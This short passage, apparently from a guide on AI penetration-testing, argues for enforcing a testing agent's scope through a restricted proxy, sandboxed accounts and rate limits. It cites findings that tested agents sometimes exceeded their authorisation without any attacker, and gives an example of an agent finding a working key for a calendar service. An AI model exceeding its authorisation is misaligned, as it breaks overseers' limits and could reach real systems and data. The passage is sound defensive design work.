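An AI agent needs these limits in its network connection and its accounts, because an instruction to stay within scope can't block a request. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested sometimes exceeded their authorisation under ordinary pressures, with no attacker involved. A testing agent is more likely to make a mistake about the boundary because it has been told to look for ways past a barrier. The reviewers can send its traffic through a proxy that permits only the agreed addresses, give it accounts that reach only invented data, and limit how fast it sends requests. If the agent finds a working key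 for the calendar service, the proxy will refuse the connection.
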